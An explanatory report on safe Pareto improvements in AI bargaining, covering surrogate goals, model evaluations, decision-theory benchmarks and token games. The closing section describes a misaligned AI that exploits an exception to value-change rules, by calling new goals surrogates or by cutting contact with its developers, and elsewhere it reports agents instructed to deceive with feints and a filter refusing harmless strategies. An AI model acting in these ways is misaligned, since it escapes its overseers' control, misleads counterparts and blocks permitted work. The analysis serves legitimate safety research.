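The penalty grows roughly with the square of the error, so it does little to correct small errors. If the saved copy gives in 70% of the time, and only the final decision is counted, a model that gives in 40% of the time incurs about 90 times the penalty of one that gives in 67% of the time. Yet either model would send Alice back to advertisements. A moderate penalty might therefore prevent the goal from collapsing without keeping it accurate enough to use.

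The saved copy can also become outdated. If Bob deliberately trains his agent to resist default threats more often, a penalty that holds its response to threats to burn money at the old 70% will make the two rates diverge. The developer would have to penalize the gap between the current rates instead.

Safe LoRA would need a similar adjustment. Azarbal and colleagues suspect that it failed in the Gemma experiment because the directions it protects come from general safety training, which may not cover excessive agreement. A developer could instead compute the directions from the model's weights just before and just after the surrogate goal was trained in. This is a guess, and it would help only if the goal occupied a small and stable set of directions.

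It may be simpler to install the goal last and reinstall it after every update, each time matching the updated model's response to default threats. But this protects Bob only if he controls the last training run, and Alice would have to verify the goal again after each installation.

### Keeping the goal outside the model

The three-step method avoids most of these difficulties because the surrogate goal is in the program code and prompts. Bob can replace the model that responds to threats without installing the goal again. Oesterheld and colleagues ran the same three steps on several models, but GPT-3.5 often refused to translate, which shows that a new model doesn't always work with old code. Further safety training could cause the same failure in a model that once worked.

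Bob could reduce this risk by upgrading only the responding model and keeping the old detector and translator. He would then depend on his supplier to keep them available, unless he ran them on his own computers.

The code also survives only as long as its operator keeps it. A new engineer might remove two apparently unnecessary calls to the model to save money, or connect a new messaging service that bypasses the detector. Bob also has a motive to delete the translator himself. Once Alice has committed herself to the money-burning threat, an agent without the translator will refuse her, and Bob's expected loss falls from $105 to nothing. If she foresees this, she will threaten the advertisements instead. A goal in the weights takes more effort to remove, but Bob could remove it with another training run, so neither arrangement is permanent without some outside check.

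### A test of persistence

A direct test needs a model whose weights the experimenter can train repeatedly. The experimenter would install the surrogate goal by fine-tuning the model on its own answers to default threats, and keep a second copy without the goal. Both copies would then go through the same further training. The experimenter needs the second copy to tell whether a change in the response to default threats came from the surrogate goal or would have happened anyway.

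The later training should consist of separate runs, each starting from the same pair of models:

- ordinary instruction data with no threats, measured after 2,500 and 5,000 examples
- reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming
- negotiations that include default threats but no threats to burn money
- examples of an agent ignoring pointless threats, none of which involve burning money
- the same examples, with 2% replaced by refusals of threats to burn money.

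A final pair should go through several of these runs in sequence, as a commercial model would. The experimenter should also repeat the harmful runs with the original surrogate-threat examples mixed in, and again with a KL penalty, and record how much each protection slows learning of the new task.

After every run, the experimenter would measure how often each copy gives in to surrogate, default and pointless threats in scenarios absent from both copies' training data. The table gives some possible results for the copy with the surrogate goal, which initially gives in to 70% of default threats, 70% of surrogate threats and 0% of pointless ones.

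| Default | Surrogate | Pointless | What Alice would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0% | Make either threat, as before |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | Make either threat, but expect less from it |
| 70% | 40% | 0% | Return to advertisements |
| 50% | 70% | 0% | Threaten to burn money more often than she would have threatened advertisements |
| 70% | 70% | 60% | Threaten to spend $5 on a pizza, which is worth $118 to her |

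The surrogate goal has survived in the first two rows. An experimenter who tracked only the surrogate rate would wrongly count the second row as a failure and the last two as successes.

Small errors matter, so the test needs many more answers than the original experiment collected. With 32 scenarios and 20 answers to each threat, the average gap between the surrogate and default rates would be uncertain by up to plus or minus 5.5 percentage points. Reducing this to one point would take about 600 answers to each threat, or 19,200 for each kind of threat at every measurement, which is feasible with a small open model. The experimenter should also install the goal several times from different random starting points, since a goal that survives in one copy may fade in another.

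## Whether models recognise and endorse safe Pareto improvements

A model needs to understand safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) if it advises someone on strategy, or negotiates for them with the power to make binding promises. It may have to come up with an SPI on its own, or at least avoid committing the person to something that rules one out. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk published plans to test whether current models can do this.

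### Six kinds of failure

The agenda defines six kinds of failure to look for. The examples in the table are invented.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Endorsing an incompatible commitment | Bob wants a permanent rule that his agent must answer every hostile advertisement with a hostile advertisement. The model writes the rule and doesn't mention what it excludes. |
| Failing to suggest an SPI | Two companies expect a ruinous price war if their talks fail, and both can make binding agreements. The model only advises them to split the difference. |
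| Misunderstanding the concept | The model has read a definition of an SPI but thinks that an even split of the market is one. |
| Reasoning badly about it | The model understands the definition but rejects a surrogate goal on the grounds that burnt money would cost Bob as much as the advertisements. |
| Overconfidence | The model is certain that any rational agent would accept an SPI. |
| Failing to deliberate | The model has a week, a search tool and a folder of papers on bargaining, but makes an irrevocable commitment in its first message. |

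An SPI has to leave both companies at least as well off as they would have been under the original strategies, whatever the outcome. The even split is easy to mistake for an SPI because it is better for both than a price war. But one company might otherwise have won the whole market, and the split would leave it worse off.

A model can commit the first failure by doing exactly what Bob asks, since the definition includes commitments that the user requests. A reasoning error counts as a failure only if it is unambiguous and clearly matters in context, and a failure to deliberate counts only if the model had a clear reason to look further and enough time and tools to do so. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's web version of the agenda, overconfidence is a kind of reasoning failure rather than a separate type.

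Commitments that are incompatible with an SPI are not always obvious. Suppose two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource, and neither can verify the other's commitment until later. Both may lock in 60% and end up in conflict. Each could try to avoid this by promising to back down if the other has already made an incompatible commitment. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that each may keep its demand unconditional in case such a promise leads the other to demand more.

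An unconditional demand for 60% does not by itself exclude a safe Pareto improvement. Both sides can keep their demands and change only what happens if those demands conflict, for example by accepting the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. A commitment to fight a real war after every such conflict would rule this out. An evaluator who counted every firm demand as a failure would penalise ordinary hard bargaining. Surrogate goals, however, arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments.

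### What is known about current models

The planned tests begin with chat conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to subagents. Later tests may use richer settings, such as the text-adventure games of MACHIAVELLI, a variant of the board game Diplomacy that rewards players for their people's welfare, and Payne's simulated nuclear crises. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives a workflow for the early stages and a rough account of what counts as unambiguously bad behaviour. Collaborators can ask for access to a private code repository.

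In its Summer Update 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk mentions a brief report on its first tests of whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs. Neither the update nor the agenda names the models or gives sample sizes or failure rates. The agenda's only finding about current models is the informal one mentioned earlier, that they mostly reasoned poorly about SPIs even with substantial context, although they helped with some conceptual tasks.

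That observation comes from specialists who use models for research, so it may reflect harder problems than Bob's agent would face. A model that cannot repair a proof about SPIs might still recognise that two companies would be better off settling their dispute less destructively. Newer models have also been released since April.

The Center also wants to find out whether models behave better after reading about SPIs, but neither document reports a result. Such a test needs disputes in which an SPI would be a bad idea as well as ones in which it would help. If the reading raised the rate at which a model recommends SPIs from 20% to 80% in both kinds of dispute, the model would only have learned to recommend whatever it had just read about. A second group of trials should use an equally long text on some other aspect of negotiation, to check that the change comes from the content about SPIs.

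Failure rates will be hard to interpret even once they are available. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that unambiguous failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts. If the true rate were 1%, an evaluator would need about 300 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The Center plans to start with simple demonstrations and revise them towards more realistic and more serious failures. This is a sensible way to find examples, but an evaluator who keeps changing the prompts until a model fails learns only that the failure is possible. Estimating how common it is would take a fresh set of prompts that nobody had chosen for their results.

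### Recognising, endorsing and using an SPI

An evaluator can use the dispute between the two companies to test whether a model recognises SPIs, endorses them, and uses them unprompted. To test recognition, the evaluator shows the model a proposed agreement and asks whether it is an SPI. To test endorsement, the evaluator asks the model to advise a company on whether to sign. To test unprompted use, the evaluator has the model negotiate for the company with no hint about SPIs.

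| Recognises it | Endorses it when asked | Uses it unprompted | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The idea does not occur to the model, so a reminder may be enough |
| Yes | No | No | The model thinks the agreement unwise, perhaps for good reasons |
| No | Yes | No | The model approves of whatever the user proposes |
| No | No | Yes | The model can find a good arrangement but does not know the concept |

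The evaluator can also propose agreements that only resemble SPIs, to detect a model that approves of everything. A coin toss would spare the companies a price war, but it might give the market to the company that would otherwise have lost it. A binding forecast of who would have won the price war is closer to an SPI, provided that the forecast is accurate and neither company changes its demands. The evaluator should judge an agreement by its effects, because an agent may negotiate an SPI without using the term or apply the term to an agreement that isn't one.

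The negotiation test is fair only if the agent can make a binding agreement. If it can only send messages, it may fail to propose an SPI because it rightly expects the other side to break any agreement.

A model will probably do worse on the third test than its results on the first two suggest. It could explain SPIs well and never propose one, just as the agents in Cosentino and colleagues' experiments understood their counterparts but didn't reliably get better deals.

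### When refusing is not a mistake

A party may have good reason to refuse an SPI, because the others may bargain harder once a breakdown is less harmful.

In the earlier example of two countries that both want a desert, the agreement replaces a war worth −3 to each side with an unarmed clash worth 1. If each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, each country expects 0.75 without the agreement and 1 with it. But suppose the second country, knowing that a clash is now less harmful, sends a tougher representative who demands the desert with probability *b*. If the first country's representative does not change, the first country now expects 1.25 − *b*. The agreement makes it worse off if *b* is more than one half, and if the second country always demands the desert, the first expects only 0.25. A model would be right to advise the first country to refuse if it had good reason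 to expect *b* to be more than one half.

The first country could insist that its counterpart send the same representative it would have sent anyway. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that this does not help against a counterpart that stays out of the agreement and bargains harder against anyone known to favour SPIs. One answer is to offer the milder outcome only to counterparts that do not bargain harder, which should remove their reason to bargain harder. This works only if counterparts respond to the details of the offer. They might instead respond to a crude signal, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all, because they fear that detailed information would leave them open to exploitation.

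The parties may also prefer different SPIs. Suppose one proposal makes an unarmed clash worth 1.8 to the first country and 0.2 to the second, and another reverses these figures. Either outcome is better for both countries than a war at −3, but each country prefers the proposal that gives it 1.8. If both insist, they face a new bargaining problem and may still go to war.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé give conditions under which agents overcome all these difficulties and individually prefer the same SPI. Their results assume that agents commit independently, hold suitable beliefs about counterparts that refuse, and can verify how each other's commitments would have responded to different commitments. Unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that the first assumption may be unnecessary, though the Center still wants to check this. It regards the other two as open to question.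 A model that rejects an SPI because one of these assumptions fails understands the theory better than one that always accepts.

Another gap, which Oesterheld pointed out and the agenda restates, is that an SPI improves on the default strategies but is not necessarily better than every alternative. For instance, Bob might do better still by committing his agent never to give in, if Alice would believe him and would not retaliate. If a model raises this possibility, that does not mean it misunderstands SPIs, but it would be overconfident to claim that the alternative is plainly superior.

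An evaluator therefore has to grade the reasons for a refusal. A reason can be good, such as "Alice will not believe that the surrogate goal is real", or it can be a factual mistake, such as "Bob will lose money whenever Alice burns hers". A model's written reasons do not always match what drives its decision, but the evaluator can check them by changing the relevant fact. If the stated reason is that Alice cannot verify the goal, the model should be less likely to refuse once she can.

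These disputes also provide a rough way to measure a model's overconfidence. Researchers agree that an SPI's definition does not guarantee that everyone will accept it, but they disagree about whether agents must keep the demands they would have made if they had known that the other side would not take part. A well-calibrated model would be confident about the first point and unsure about the second. But there are so few specialists that expert opinion may be the views of a handful of people who work together.

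### A benchmark for research on SPIs

The Center also wants to use AI systems as research assistants, and it is building a benchmark to decide which tasks it can trust them with. These tasks include finding places where a complex document confuses different notions of what an agent would have done without SPIs, separating important objections from superficially plausible ones, proving new results, and helping to evaluate the work of other models or people. Another task is to reproduce results that the Center knows but has not published, which a model cannot recall from its training data.

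The benchmark should show which tasks a model can complete alone and at which steps it should consult a researcher. For now, the Center on Long-Term Risk plans to use it internally rather than offer it to AI companies as a training target, partly because better general reasoning about such concepts could also have harmful uses. By summer, the center was still building the benchmark and said that a lack of staff was holding back its SPI work.

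### Tests of decision-theoretic reasoning

DTBench, a benchmark from a team at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, covers a related subject, problems in which an agent's decision is evidence about what similar agents do or about what someone has predicted. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it has 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions, most of them by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers and test capability. The other 130 test attitudes, so the benchmark measures whether a model understands a theory separately from whether it endorses it. A test of SPIs should do the same.

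The best-known case is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1,000 in an open box, and has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expected the player to take just the closed box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already in them. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do so usually find the million. A capability question might be what each theory recommends, and an attitude question might be what the model itself would do.

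Decision theory may affect whether an agent accepts an SPI. If Bob's and Alice's agents run on the same model, a decision by Bob's agent to bargain harder is evidence that Alice's will too. An evidential reasoner would see this as a reason for restraint, while a causal reasoner would not. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers it an open question how such attitudes affect SPIs, so a high DTBench score is not evidence that a model would use SPIs well.

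More capable models tend to favour evidential decision theory. Oesterheld and co-authors first found this pattern in 2025, and Anthropic found it again when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. In later DTBench results, the correlation between capability and rejecting causal answers was 0.97 for Anthropic's models, about 0.55 for OpenAI's and 0.8 for all models together. Among Anthropic's flagship models, rejecting causal answers correlates just as strongly with release date, so a change in training could explain the pattern instead of capability. Better understanding of the scenarios does not fully explain it, since general capability still predicted a model's attitude after researchers accounted for that understanding.

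The attitude scores partly measure things other than preference. Emery Cooper examined the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the evidential answer, and found that 16 were confounded and 17 were not. In one confounded question, an assistant notices that a program will teach an AI agent to behave more as causal decision theory recommends, and the model is asked whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus answered "no" all four times. This counts as the causal answer, but a model could give it because it sees no duty to warn. Questions about SPIs could easily have the same fault. A model asked whether Bob should adopt a surrogate goal might answer "no" because it disapproves of negotiating with extortionists.

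A model's answers can also depend on how the question is worded. In one informal test of Newcomb's problem, Anthropic's Claude Fable took both boxes under the default prompt but only the closed box when told to disregard the consensus among philosophers. Its first answer may have partly reflected what it thought experts believe. Someone testing whether a model endorses SPIs should therefore ask separately what the model would do and what it believes specialists would recommend.

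### From attitudes to choices

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on this kind of reasoning. Nine models played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after being told how similar they were to the other player, from 0% to 100%. The researchers collected ten answers for each setting.

Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, and most or all of the change came before the score reached 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and its reasoning tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it could not influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, in 70% of its answers, but never cooperated at 100%. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every score. With ten answers per setting, the 70% figure could easily be off by 15 points,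 but Claude's return to constant defection is too large a change to be noise.

Some models treated the score as the probability *x* that the other player would make the same choice. They still had to assume what the other player would do otherwise. This assumption matters a lot with the textbook payoffs, where each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0.

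| If the other player does not make the same choice, it will | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Cooperate if *x* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect anyway | 3*x* | 1 | 33% |
| Do the opposite | 3*x* | 5 − 4*x* | 71% |

Kundu and colleagues found that models usually made the first assumption but occasionally the second, so two models could calculate correctly from the same score of 50% and still choose differently. In a test of SPIs, two models could likewise disagree because they expect different behaviour from a counterpart that refuses. The evaluator should state what the counterpart will do, or ask the model what it expects, before calling either answer an error.

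Other results suggest that models do not always use the score sensibly. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were random noise. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described differences between the players instead of similarities. So a model can write a plausible argument about correlated decisions and still react to cues that should not matter.

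The similarity score also had less effect in Chicken, where it influenced the models mainly when it was low. This limits what we can learn about SPIs from the experiment, because Chicken is closer to a dispute in which both sides make incompatible demands. The players also couldn't propose new agreements, so the experiment tested how models respond to a familiar dilemma, not whether they would think of a way to make conflict less harmful.

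### The case for testing today's models

When the agenda appeared, a reader asked why AI systems powerful enough to cause catastrophic conflict would not work out SPIs for themselves, and what tests of current models could reveal about such systems. DTBench gives the first objection some support, because later models generally understand its problems better even though, as far as anyone knows, nobody has trained them specifically to handle SPIs.

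The Center on Long-Term Risk agrees that advanced systems will probably use SPIs by default. It worries that earlier systems, or the people who direct them, will make commitments that rule SPIs out. It also doubts that general progress will necessarily produce careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. If the worry is right, the models that matter are those that advise people before the most capable systems exist, and some may already be in use.

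The other part of the objection is harder to answer. One reply was that safety researchers commonly study current systems to prepare for more dangerous ones. But the practice being common does not show that it works here, and the agenda itself says that the evidence may not transfer well. If the tests prove uninformative, the Center would shift its effort to conceptual research and preparing AI research assistants.

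Another reader argued that sufficiently rational agents would not need SPIs, because they would adopt policies that make threats unprofitable. But a threatener may commit before learning the target's policy. If Alice has committed to running the advertisements because she wrongly expected Bob's agent to give in, the agent's refusal won't stop her, even if refusing is the ideal policy.

Testing successive models on the same private questions would help to settle how strong the first objection is. If mistakes about the definition disappear within a generation or two, there is little reason to train models to avoid them. The Center warns that such training could make models delay commitments that would have supported an SPI.

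Attitudes may not improve in the same way. The agenda cites Cooper and others for the claim that attitudes to decision theory are not self-correcting. An agent that accepts causal decision theory will judge a proposal to abandon it by causal standards, and may see no reason to change even if it understands the alternative well. If a model's willingness to use SPIs depends on such attitudes, a later model could answer every question about SPIs correctly and still refuse to use one.

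## Committing agents to play a less costly game

A developer can also commit an agent to certain actions without changing its goals. Before a dispute, the parties commit to settle it through a token game and then carry out whatever the result requires. The agents bargain for what their principals really want, so developers don't have to train a surrogate goal such as an aversion to burnt money, preserve it through later updates or prove that it exists. But the commitments must hold even when one party would rather back out.

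### From symbols to real actions

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's substitute for Chicken depends on the second player's option to concede, a dominated action that nobody would take by default. If she concedes, the first player gets 8 and she gets nothing. Their total of 8 is the largest they can reach, and a binding agreement lets them reach it and share it.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Both players commit to a table that assigns real actions and payments to every pair of symbols.
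2. Each player privately picks a symbol, token Dare or token Swerve.
3. They reveal their symbols at the same moment.
4. They do what the table prescribes for that pair.

| Symbols (first, second) | Real actions | Payment from first to second | Result | Same choices in the original game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Swerve | Dare, Concede | 3 | 5, 3 | 5, 1 |
| Swerve, Dare | Dare, Concede | 5 | 3, 5 | 1, 5 |
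| Swerve, Swerve | Dare, Concede | 4 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Dare, Dare | A lottery: both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | None | −2, −2 on average | −9, −9 |

In the first row, the first player actually dares and the second concedes. He then pays her 3 of his 8, which leaves him with 5 and her with 3. The other payments are calculated the same way. The real actions need not resemble the symbols. In the second row, for example, the second player concedes although she picked token Dare, and the payment compensates her.

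The agreement retains the crash, and the lottery keeps it bad enough to preserve the original incentives. If two token Dares instead led both players to swerve safely for 3 each, token Dare would give a player at least as high a payoff as token Swerve whatever the other player did. Both players would then pick it, and a player who would have won 5 in the original game would get only 3.

### What burning, paying and betting add

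Some token games need no payments. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe two countries that dispute a seaway newly free of ice. Neither would normally claim the other's established territory, because international outrage would make the claim backfire. But if both make such claims, one with its navy and the other by announcement, the payoffs are 8 and −1. The countries can draw lots over who gets the 8, with odds of two to one, and so replace an outcome worth 5 and 0 with one worth 5 and 2 on average.

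Such arrangements are rare because each player's payoffs in the substitute game must be a linear function of their payoffs in the original. Pareto-optimal outcomes must keep their original payoffs, and if two of them give a player different payoffs, the function is fixed and none of that player's payoffs can change.

Burning money helps when an otherwise good outcome gives one player more than the players' incentives allow. In one of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's examples, an outcome gives the players 4 and 0, and the nearest improvement gives them 5 each. The second player's incentives require him to stay at 0, so he commits to burn his 5, and the first player gains 1. In a two-player game with no ordinary token-game improvement, burning money can make only one player better off.

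Payments help more often because only the total payoff has to be feasible. They can work even in a game with no dominated actions. Suppose Chicken has no Concede, but the first player gets 6 instead of 5 when he dares and the other swerves. That outcome has a total of 7, one more than the other safe outcomes. The best token game uses the difference to raise the first player's payoff from −9 to −6 when they crash and from 1 to 2 when he yields. The second player gains nothing in any outcome.

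If every safe outcome has the same total payoff, as in ordinary Chicken without Concede, payments between the players cannot help, but an outsider can. The players always avoid the real crash, and they sell the outsider a security that obliges them to pay its holder 24 if both pick token Dare. Each then pays 12 out of a safe payoff of 3, so two token Dares still leave each player with −9. If the buyer expects each player to pick token Dare one time in six, the security is worth 24/36, or 2/3, and each player keeps half the price.

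The deal is safe only for the players, because the buyer is making an ordinary bet. The players must not commit themselves to particular symbols before the sale, since they could raise the price by making token crashes more likely. The buyer must be unable to influence the players' choices, and the price should stay hidden in escrow until both players have chosen, so that neither treats it as a forecast of what the other will do.

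### How often random games allow an improvement

To compare these methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games for each size from three to nine actions per player, drawing every payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For each game, a program deleted the dominated actions and searched for the SPI with the largest total gain, treating all remaining outcomes as equally likely. The average gains below appear to count games without an SPI as zero gain.

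| Method | Games with an SPI | Games where both players can gain | Average total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a single result | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| The same, with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% | 0.050 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.1% | 0.046 |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 8.0% | 0.049 |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% | 0.151 |
| Giving representatives altered goals | 6.4% | 6.4% | 0.042 |
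| The same, with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0.053 |

Token games with payments produce improvements far more often than the alternatives, but 71% of those improvements benefit only one player. If the parties sign only when both can gain, the success rate falls to 13.3%, three percentage points above the rate for a single agreed result with payments. The player who gains could pay the other to consent, but he would then be worse off in any outcome that the agreement does not improve for him, so the deal would no longer be safe.

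Payments also give the players more to disagree about. When both can gain but they prefer different token games with payments, a player gets on average only 9% of her best possible gain under the other's favourite, compared with 46% for altered goals without payments. A standard bargaining compromise would give each player 62% of her best possible gain with payments and 82% without.

Payoffs drawn from a normal distribution gave similar results, and deleting actions that are dominated only by a mixture of other actions raised the leading figure to 52%. These percentages measure how often an improvement exists in theory, assuming isomorphic play. No agent played any of the games, and the payoffs in real disputes are not random.

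### Promises that outsiders can check afterwards

Sauerberg and Oesterheld call a commitment ex post verifiable if anyone watching the game can detect a breach. "I will pay 3 if the symbols are Dare and Swerve" is verifiable in this sense, but "my agent hates burnt money" is not. Courts can enforce verifiable commitments, and a party that breaks one can lose its reputation. Such commitments suit language-model agents because an observer can check them from the record of moves and payments, without seeing the agents' weights.

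Cryptography can stop an agent from waiting to see the other's symbol before choosing its own. Each agent publishes a scrambled version of its symbol, which it can later unlock but not change, and reveals the symbol once both versions are public. A similar protocol lets two agents flip a coin remotely, so neither can rig a lottery.

A breach discovered only afterwards may already have done its damage. In the Chicken agreement, the first player can gain 5 by keeping the largest payment, so the second should insist that he deposit it in advance. The lottery is harder to enforce. A player who owes a crash can get 1 instead of −9 by swerving at the last moment, so the penalty has to outweigh a gain of 10. If both would rather skip the crash, neither will complain about the other. To avoid this problem, they could both swerve and burn 5 each, which also comes to −2. Once payments are available,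 burning adds no useful new payoffs, but an automatic escrow service could carry it out in place of a crash that nobody wants to carry out.

No one can tell from the record whether an agent picked the symbol that matches its choice in the original game. An agent doesn't break any promise by playing more boldly in token games.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* covers two other commitments. The first is for a player to give up certain actions, which for a software agent might mean losing access to a tool. Deciding whether a game has any SPI of this form is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on all large games. The second is to play a token game that uses lotteries, which a standard optimisation program can find quickly.

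The players can also reveal what they would have done by default and commit to a milder version of it. If all of them can do this credibly, the improvement no longer depends on how they play a substitute game, but Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider such credible disclosure a strong assumption. A developer might have a copy of the model decide as if the original dispute were real, log its decision and use code to convert that decision into the milder version. The copy would have to decide without knowing about the conversion, or it might choose more aggressive actions.

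### Models that read each other's commitments

A language-model agent should choose the symbol and leave the mapping to ordinary code. The mapping is a short table, and a program that controls the agent's tools and funds can execute it more reliably than a model can. The parties also have to check the table before they sign. A few lines of code would have caught an error in the published token game for the seaway. The game lists −5.5 for a clash of two navies, but the stated rule, 0.6 times the original payoff plus 2, turns −10 into −4. With −5.5, the two games are not isomorphic. A fair coin between war and joint control would give the correct figure.

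If each agent's participation depends on the other's, the agents need to read each other's commitments. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe programs that handle this through renegotiation. Each program checks whether its counterpart also renegotiates, then works out the outcome their default programs would produce. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, each plays its part in it. Otherwise, it acts as it would have by default. For instance, two scheduling assistants that would each insist on their own principal's favourite slot by default could instead move to a third slot acceptable to both.

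This design assumes that programs read each other perfectly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in an open tournament in 2013, attempts to analyze opponents' code failed so badly that the top three programs ignored that code and played at random. Language models may do better, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters of one another's policies.

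*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well models read strategic code, using 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' class names were uninformative, and 84% when random strings replaced every name. Models made more mistakes on programs that use chance, so they may also have more trouble with token games that include lotteries.

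A 12% error rate could be dangerous if it carried over to commitments. Suppose the two countries from the desert example use renegotiating programs, and each independently recognises the other's program 88% of the time. In 21% of disputes, exactly one country would recognise the other's program and leave its army at home. That country would lose 5, compared with 3 in a war. The programs should therefore confirm to each other that they agree before either acts, or a neutral computer should run both.

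Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had pairs of Kimi K2 agents write programs for ten successive matches, with each agent able to read its opponent's previous program. Agents told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often, but didn't earn much more than them. Only these agents made much use of feints, programs apparently written to mislead a reader. The study reports payoffs but no cooperation rate. The programs inspected each other's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, as the agents came to rely on what had happened in earlier matches. In a one-off commitment, a counterpart has no earlier matches to learn from, and because the program it reads could be a feint, it should probably accept only a standard program it can compare line by line.

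Commitments in plain language are easier to write but leave more to interpretation. Glass ran a tournament of nine strategies for a game in which one player reads the other's strategy, then either shares a sum equally or keeps it all. Claude Opus 4.6 applied each strategy to every other and to itself, and shared in 55 of the 81 cases (68%). This rate depends on the mix of strategies, which included one that always shares and one that never does, so it does not measure the model's own willingness to cooperate.

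The agreement between readers is more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the same decision in 79 cases and Claude Fable 5 in 78. All the disagreements were about borderline classifications, such as whether a strategy counted as reciprocal. These results don't show how the models would handle a text written to deceive them. In eight cases, Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filter rejected a harmless strategy and another model had to take over. An agent whose filter did this during a real negotiation might miss a deal it would have accepted.

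Glass points out another difficulty with the rule "share if and only if the other would share with me". When two players both follow it, the rule is satisfied whether both share or neither does. The model chose sharing, but the rule didn't require it. Two agents that each promise to join a token game if the other joins face the same ambiguity, so their contract should state who moves first or have both sign at once.

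Models seem able to use agreements that someone else enforces. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. When a game was played only once and without any mechanism, the models never cooperated. The most effective mechanisms were contracts, which set payments that depend on the players' actions, and mediators, which act for everyone who delegates to them. But the players in these dilemmas can see what will happen without an agreement, so they can agree on something better. Token games are for disputes like Chicken, where each side may expect to win.

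### Binding actions or changing goals

In the running example, a token game cannot replace Bob's surrogate goal, even with payments. If Bob gives in, he loses $150 and Alice gains $200. Their combined payoff of $50 is the highest available, so the token game must leave this outcome unchanged. Bob's payoff from giving in lies between his payoffs from no threat ($0) and an executed threat (−$300). To keep his incentives in proportion, a token game that softened the −$300 to −$225 would also have to lower the $0 to −$75, leaving him worse off whenever Alice made no threat. Only Alice could gain from such an agreement, whereas the surrogate goal saves Bob $90 on average.

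The surrogate goal does not have this limit because it separates what the agent tries to avoid from what hurts Bob. In a token game, the agent bargains over Bob's real payoffs, so any change to them also changes the agent's incentives.

An outside bettor could help. If the bettor also expects the agent to refuse 30% of the time, the security is worth $135, or $67.50 to each side. But Alice would then earn $67.50 just for being in a dispute with Bob, which would give her a reason to start one.

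| | Surrogate goal | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| What the parties must trust | Bob's agent responds to burnt money as it would to advertisements | Everyone will carry out the agreed table |
| How they can check | Tests or inspection of the agent | The record of moves and payments |
| Who must take part | Bob changes his agent, and Alice only chooses a threat | Every party |
| If the other side ignores it | Alice threatens advertisements, as before | They play the original game |
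| If one side cheats | Bob removes the goal once Alice has committed, and she burns $100 for nothing | The first player keeps his 8, and the second gets 0 |

A breach of the token agreement can leave the second player worse off than if she had never signed, since she could have earned at least 1 by swerving in the original game. A deposit or an outside enforcer can protect her, but these are easier to arrange between companies or governments that already make contracts with each other than between Bob and his extorter. A court is also unlikely to enforce an agreement on how to settle an extortion demand.

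## Developers' rules and the risk of ruling out later improvements

Token games depend on commitments that the parties cannot easily break. Such commitments can also prevent a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), even when a developer makes them for unrelated reasons. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval because they worry that it might acquire dangerous goals. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal.

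Threats could still matter when there is nobody left to harm, because the AI might be using resources for purposes that people had cared about, and a rival could threaten those purposes. The rule would also apply in milder cases, such as a long loss of contact.

### An exception for surrogate goals

The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests an exception that would let the AI change its values by adopting a surrogate goal if it cannot possibly consult a human. It thinks this would keep the option open with minimal risk of misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. When no human can respond, requiring approval gives no one a chance to catch a mistake. A genuine surrogate goal would also leave the AI's other goals unchanged.

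The case against the exception is that a flat prohibition works partly because the AI does not have to judge which changes are good. With the exception, it must judge whether a new goal is a surrogate and whether humans are out of reach. An AI whose values had already gone wrong would have a motive to answer yes to both. It could describe almost any new goal as a surrogate, and it could cut off contact with its developers to put them out of reach.

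A well-meaning AI could also misapply the exception. Suppose it considers changing its values a million times, and the exception applies in only one of those cases. If it wrongly applies the exception in one of every 10,000 other cases, it will make about 100 unauthorised changes for each legitimate one.

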